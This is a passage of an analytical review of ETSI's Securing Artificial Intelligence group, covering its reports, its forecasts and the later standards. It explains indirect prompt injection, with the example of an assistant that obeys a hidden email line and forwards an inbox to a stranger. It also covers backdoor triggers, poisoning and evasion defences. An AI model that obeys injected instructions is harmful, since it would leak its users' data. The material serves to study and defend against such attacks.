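The group's assumption about general AI has aged worst. Its members wrote in 2022 that AI close to "independent sentience" was "likely to be decades away at least", so they would concentrate on software for specific, pre-defined tasks. They treated general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle any intellectual task about as well as a human, as too unlikely to plan for. This confused sentience with general intelligence. Securing a system depends heavily on the range of things it can do and hardly at all on whether it is sentient.

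By 2026 a single commercial model could translate a contract, write a program and carry out a long piece of work on a computer. Such a model certainly doesn't fit the group's definition of narrow AI, "applying intelligence to only one context", though people disagree about whether to call it general intelligence. Setting general AI aside as "decades away at least" was a mistake, although many people made it in 2022. It's harder to excuse in the revision of March 2025, where ETSI kept the forecast.

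### Prompt injection and AI agents

Neither of the group's reports mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions that override those of its developer or user. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. An assistant summarising an inbox might then obey a line in one message and forward the other messages to a stranger.

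The omission is understandable because both reports came out before ChatGPT made this kind of model widely popular. Their categories are also broad enough to include prompt injection, which is an attack through the input that makes a model do the wrong thing. ETSI listed "outsiders" among the people to consider and defined them as anyone who can influence a system's inputs, including through incidental access. That definition fits the sender of the malicious email well. But the group's examples of evasion were mostly small changes that made a model mislabel something, so a reader in 2022 would not have learned from them that ordinary text could take control of an assistant.

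The group did slightly better on AI agents, which are systems that act towards a goal with little supervision. It expected agents to carry out attacks, and warned that any connected sensor or actuator might be available to "a motivated AI". It discussed agents as targets only in a short passage on reinforcement learning, in which an attacker tampers with an agent's training environment so that the agent learns harmful behaviour. The group didn't consider somebody hijacking a finished agent and using its access to email, files or payments. This is probably because it assumed narrow AI, such as an image classifier, which can only give wrong labels if hijacked.

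Neither the revised problem statement of 2025 nor the threats chapter of the revised ontology mentions prompt injection. The European Standard that followed does address indirect prompt injection, according to arc42's summary of it, *ETSI EN 304 223*.

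## What did its other reports recommend, and how much of the programme was completed?

ISG SAI published nine Group Reports between December 2020 and the end of 2023, but no specifications. It left six documents unfinished when it closed, and its successor, TC SAI, seems to have published the last of them in May 2026. Most of the nine reports are about protecting AI systems from attack. The group wrote much less about defending against AI, and none of its reports was mainly about using AI for security.

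| Report | Published | Subject | Later TC SAI edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR SAI 001 | January 2022 | Threat ontology | TS 104 050, March 2025 |
| GR SAI 002 | August 2021 | Data supply chain security | TR 104 048, January 2025 |
| GR SAI 004 | December 2020 | Problem statement | TR 104 221, January 2025 |
| GR SAI 005 | March 2021 | Mitigation strategies | TR 104 222, July 2024 |
| GR SAI 006 | March 2022 | Role of hardware | None confirmed |
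| GR SAI 007 | 2023 | Explicability and transparency | Planned for 2024 |
| GR SAI 009 | February 2023 | Computing platforms | Planned for 2024 |
| GR SAI 011 | 2023 | Deepfakes | TR 104 062, July 2024 |
| GR SAI 013 | March 2023 | Proofs of concept | TR 104 067, April 2024 |

### Defending a model

The March 2021 *Mitigation Strategy Report* (ETSI, 2021) is probably the most useful of the nine reports to an engineer. It surveys defences for deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and sorts them by the attack they address. Poisoning and backdoor attacks interfere with training, while evasion, model stealing and data extraction target a model in use.

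ETSI also separated defences that change the model, such as by retraining it, from defences that leave it unchanged. The distinction matters to a company that buys a finished model and can't retrain it, as a telecoms operator might. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Attack | Defence that changes the model | Defence that leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Remove training examples that make the model worse | Combine the answers of models trained on different data |
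| Backdoor | Cut out the least important neurons and retrain | Disturb the input and see whether the answer stays suspiciously fixed |
| Evasion | Train the model on correctly labelled attack inputs | Add random noise to the input and see whether the answer changes |
| Model stealing | Build in a hidden watermark | Limit how many queries a user can make |
| Data extraction | Add noise during training | Make the model's confidence scores less precise |

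A developer can find poisoned examples by training the model with and without each one and discarding those that do harm. With a million pictures of road signs, that would take about a million training runs. If the developer knows where the pictures came from, they can test each source as a group instead, and 100 sources would need only about 100 runs. But this relies on an accurate record of sources, which an attacker may also be able to falsify.

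ETSI also suggested measuring accuracy separately for each type of input. If stop signs make up 2% of the test pictures, a model that misreads them all can still score 98% overall.

The backdoor test in the table works because a hidden trigger tends to dominate the model's answer. The model's answers will vary when different patterns are overlaid on an ordinary picture of a stop sign, but if the picture also contains the attacker's yellow square, the model may keep answering "speed limit" whatever the overlay. ETSI warned that not every trigger behaves this way.

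Evasion receives the most attention. In adversarial training, the developer searches for small changes that fool the model, gives the altered pictures their correct labels and trains on them. ETSI considered this comparatively effective, but it lengthens training and gives only a limited level of protection. Some researchers try to prove that no small change can fool the model on a given input:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

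Here x is the original picture, x′ is an altered one, f gives the model's output and ε is the largest change considered. Exact proof methods work only on small networks. Approximate methods can handle larger ones, but they may reject a robust model.

Such a proof also covers only the changes the formula measures. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, so a guarantee against slight changes across the whole picture doesn't cover it. ETSI acknowledged that these measures of distance match human perception poorly.

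Defences against theft also have drawbacks. An owner can watermark a model by training it to give a preset answer to a secret input, which is a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. If a rival's model gives the same answer, the owner has evidence of copying, but they cannot test a copy that the thief keeps private. Adding noise during training makes it hard to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the data, but it significantly reduces the accuracy of large models trained on complex data.

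ETSI acknowledged that researchers were proposing and breaking defences against evasion "at high speed", and that most of the methods came from academic work that relied on particular assumptions. It was also still unclear how defences against different attacks interfere with one another. ETSI argued that a breakable defence can still be worth having, because it takes attackers more effort to get past it. That is sensible for a low-value target, but the group predicted in its ontology that AI would make attacks easier, which would weaken this protection.

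ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) still contains an error that reverses one piece of advice. ETSI wrote that when nobody can update a deployed model, only defences that change the model are possible, but it must have meant defences that leave the model unchanged. The references in that edition also stop at 2021, so it does not cover the research on large language models that followed ChatGPT.

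### Data, hardware and computing platforms

Training data often passes through many parties before it reaches a developer. In ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), the group found no laws, policies or standards dealing specifically with the security of that chain. It thought that ordinary cybersecurity practice would handle many of the threats, but that standards and guidance written for AI data would still be worthwhile.

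The group reviewed several technical remedies, including federated learning, cryptography and analysis of datasets and models, none of which is sufficient alone. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a dataset has changed since its publisher released it, but not that the data was accurate to begin with. Analysing the trained model may reveal poisoning that a check of the data missed.

ETSI had promised requirements for future standards, but the finished report ends with general principles for designing a data supply chain. It leaves out data theft, which the group considered a conventional security problem, so it deals much more with integrity than with confidentiality.

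ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022) covers the protections hardware can offer and what AI systems need from it. As the mitigation report describes, an attacker with access to a device may read a model's parameters directly from its memory, or work them out from side channels, which are physical traces such as power use. Secure hardware can help against both. When it announced the hardware report, ETSI (2022) also mentioned attackers using AI against hardware.

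The group returned to the subject in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023). A typical platform is a server with specialised AI chips, an operating system and drivers. An attacker who controls the platform controls every application on it. The group also reasoned that a platform could meet security needs shared by many applications, so developers wouldn't have to meet them separately.

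If a hospital and a bank rent space on the same server, for instance, one might try to reach the other's data through the shared hardware. The framework therefore includes a way to isolate each customer's share of the AI chips. It also includes ways to encrypt models and data, protect logs, recover interrupted training and detect attacks on a model in use. The group described the components, the interfaces between them and the steps in each procedure, which makes the framework much closer to an engineering design than the mitigation survey is.

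### Explanations, deepfakes and proofs of concept

The report on explicability and transparency sets out steps designers can take to "show their working" and open a system to examination. According to ETSI, it covers static and dynamic forms of both, which presumably means documents prepared in advance and records made while the system runs. In ETSI's example of the biased recruitment system, an examiner would find the discriminatory filter in the system's reasoning. That seems plausible if somebody wrote the filter as a rule. It would be much harder if a neural network had learned the same bias from past hiring decisions, because there might be no rule to find.

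The deepfake report covers faking a person's identity in sound, video or text. The 2024 edition proposes technical and organisational measures and discusses their limits, according to *certification and evaluation*, a catalogue from KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus. A technical measure might be software that looks for signs of manipulation, while an organisational one might be a rule that employees must ring back on a known number before transferring money. Such a rule could have stopped the $240,000 voice fraud in the group's ontology.

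The last report, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Proofs of Concepts Framework* (2023), describes in seven pages a "lightweight" way for several organisations to run a trial together. ETSI wanted such trials because people had little practical understanding of how to carry out a damaging attack on AI or respond to one.

There is no public sign that the group ran any trials using the framework. ETSI's account of 2023 mentions the framework but no project that used it, and the group had only nine months left when the framework came out. This was a loss, because trials with working systems could have shown which of the academic defences were worth using.

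### The unfinished work

Six documents passed to TC SAI, and ETSI expected to publish them in early 2024. The table shows how far each had progressed by March 2023, according to *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a review for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Document | State in March 2023 | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative AI | Early draft | TR 104 031, February 2024 |
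| Traceability of AI models | Early draft | TR 104 032, February 2024 |
| Privacy | Final draft | TR 104 225, April 2024 |
| Security testing | Stable draft | TR 104 066, July 2024 |
| AI in the telecoms sector | Not listed | June 2025 |
| Computing platform security | Not listed | Probably TS 104 033, May 2026 |

Five of these were Group Reports and one was a Group Specification. The specification was probably the one on computing platforms, because the group had already published a report on that subject. If so, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is the finished version, more than two years late. The telecoms document was also slow to appear, which is a little surprising because telecoms companies helped to found the group.

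In early 2021 Leadbeater told the trade site embedded.com that he expected technical specifications in about another 12 months, with one on security testing by the second or third quarter of that year, according to *ETSI Unveils First AI Security Standard Blueprint*, a repost that appears to have reworded the original interview. These estimates were much too optimistic. He also promised reports on mitigation, data and the ontology over the coming quarters, and the group published all three by January 2022.

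The testing document was not published until July 2024, as a report that sets no requirements. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers how to generate tests, how to judge the results and when to stop testing. When testers don't know the correct answer in advance, they can check whether the system's answers to related inputs fit together as expected. For example, a slightly rotated picture of a stop sign should get the same answer as the original.

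Testers can decide when to stop by measuring how many of a network's neurons the tests have activated. It is doubtful that this measures security well. A paper in ETSI's own reference list is titled *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. The report covers only the machine learning component, not its integration with the rest of a system, which also needs testing.

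### How much of the mandate did the reports cover?

The group covered the defence of AI systems best. Its reports on mitigation, data, hardware and computing platforms are mainly about this, as is most of the problem statement.

The group did less work on AI as a threat. Only the deepfake report is devoted to the subject, although the ontology and the problem statement discuss AI attackers and the hardware report discusses them briefly. The group produced no separate report on malware that AI helps to write or disguise, which Leadbeater had given as an example of this part of the mandate.

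The use of AI for defence made up a third of the mandate but was the most neglected part, with no report of its own. The ontology lists it as one possible role for AI, and the plan for the hardware report, as ETSI (2022) described it, included ways to protect hardware with AI. Perhaps the members felt that security companies were already building such tools and didn't need their help.

The founders had also worried about harm "by design", without any attacker. The explicability report addresses this most directly, through its example of the recruitment system, whose designer intended the harm. The problem statement has a chapter on "unintentional factors" such as bias, which is usually a flaw in the data or the design. None of the nine reports is about the separate problem of an AI system that pursues a goal nobody meant to give it, which an explanation of the system's stated purpose would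 not reveal.

### Reception

Bezombes and colleagues described ISG SAI as a "pre-standardisation group" and called its work and that of the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI "all positive". The praise isn't independent, because the group had elected Cadzow, one of the review's three authors, as its chair a month before the review came out.

The review's main argument is also in tension with the case for the group. Bezombes and colleagues argued that AI is essentially software, so existing standards for information security and quality management can reduce many of its risks if somebody explains how to apply them. Poisoning, for example, is a form of data manipulation, which quality standards already address under another name. Leadbeater had argued in 2021 that the usual IT precautions would not carry over to AI. Both are probably partly right. Access controls protect a training set much as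 they protect any other file, but they can't stop someone from putting a sticker on a road sign so that an AI system misreads it.

The reviewers accepted that existing standards had gaps:

- Organisations had no adequate way to trace data and AI components through their whole life.
- Standards lacked metrics and testing procedures suited to machine learning.
- Defences against poisoning and evasion were still too immature to standardise fully.
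- No standard adequately covered the skills that auditors and testers of AI systems need.

ISG SAI was working on the right problems, with drafts on traceability and testing, but it finished neither. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024), from ETSI's technical committee TC SAI, later covered how to trace data, processing steps and outputs. Because it was a report, it could describe good practice but not require it.

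The reviewers' first recommendation was a common terminology, including a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The group had published its ontology for much the same purpose more than a year earlier, but the ontology evidently hadn't become the shared vocabulary that ETSI wanted. The reviewers listed it as one of several attempts to define AI, and noted that the CEN and CENELEC committee would use terms from the international bodies ISO and IEC.

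There is little other evidence that the reports were used. The mitigation report has an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but a listing doesn't show that anyone applied it. The entry describes the aim as "guidelines", whereas ETSI called the finished document a technical survey, which suggests that the group lowered its ambitions. The later European Standard doesn't include any of the group's reports in its references. Detailed published criticism is also hard to find, perhaps because few people outside standards work read the reports.

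### Were reports the right place to start?

ETSI began by choosing a few core problems to research and document, according to Cybersecurity Magazine. There is a good case for doing this before setting requirements. A requirement to "test for poisoning" means little if one laboratory checks only the training data and another also checks the model file. Requirements set too early can also entrench a weak defence. For example, some researchers had proposed compressing images to remove an attacker's changes, but by 2017 others had shown how to make changes that survive compression. A specification that required this defence in 2021 would have given its users false confidence.

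But the argument applies mainly to defences that were still being researched. Limiting the number of queries a user can make was already a familiar precaution when the group listed it in March 2021. ETSI first published a requirement of this kind in April 2025, in TS 104 223, which mentions query limits only as an example. The group could have put simple measures like this into a Group Specification several years earlier and left the unsettled ones in its reports.
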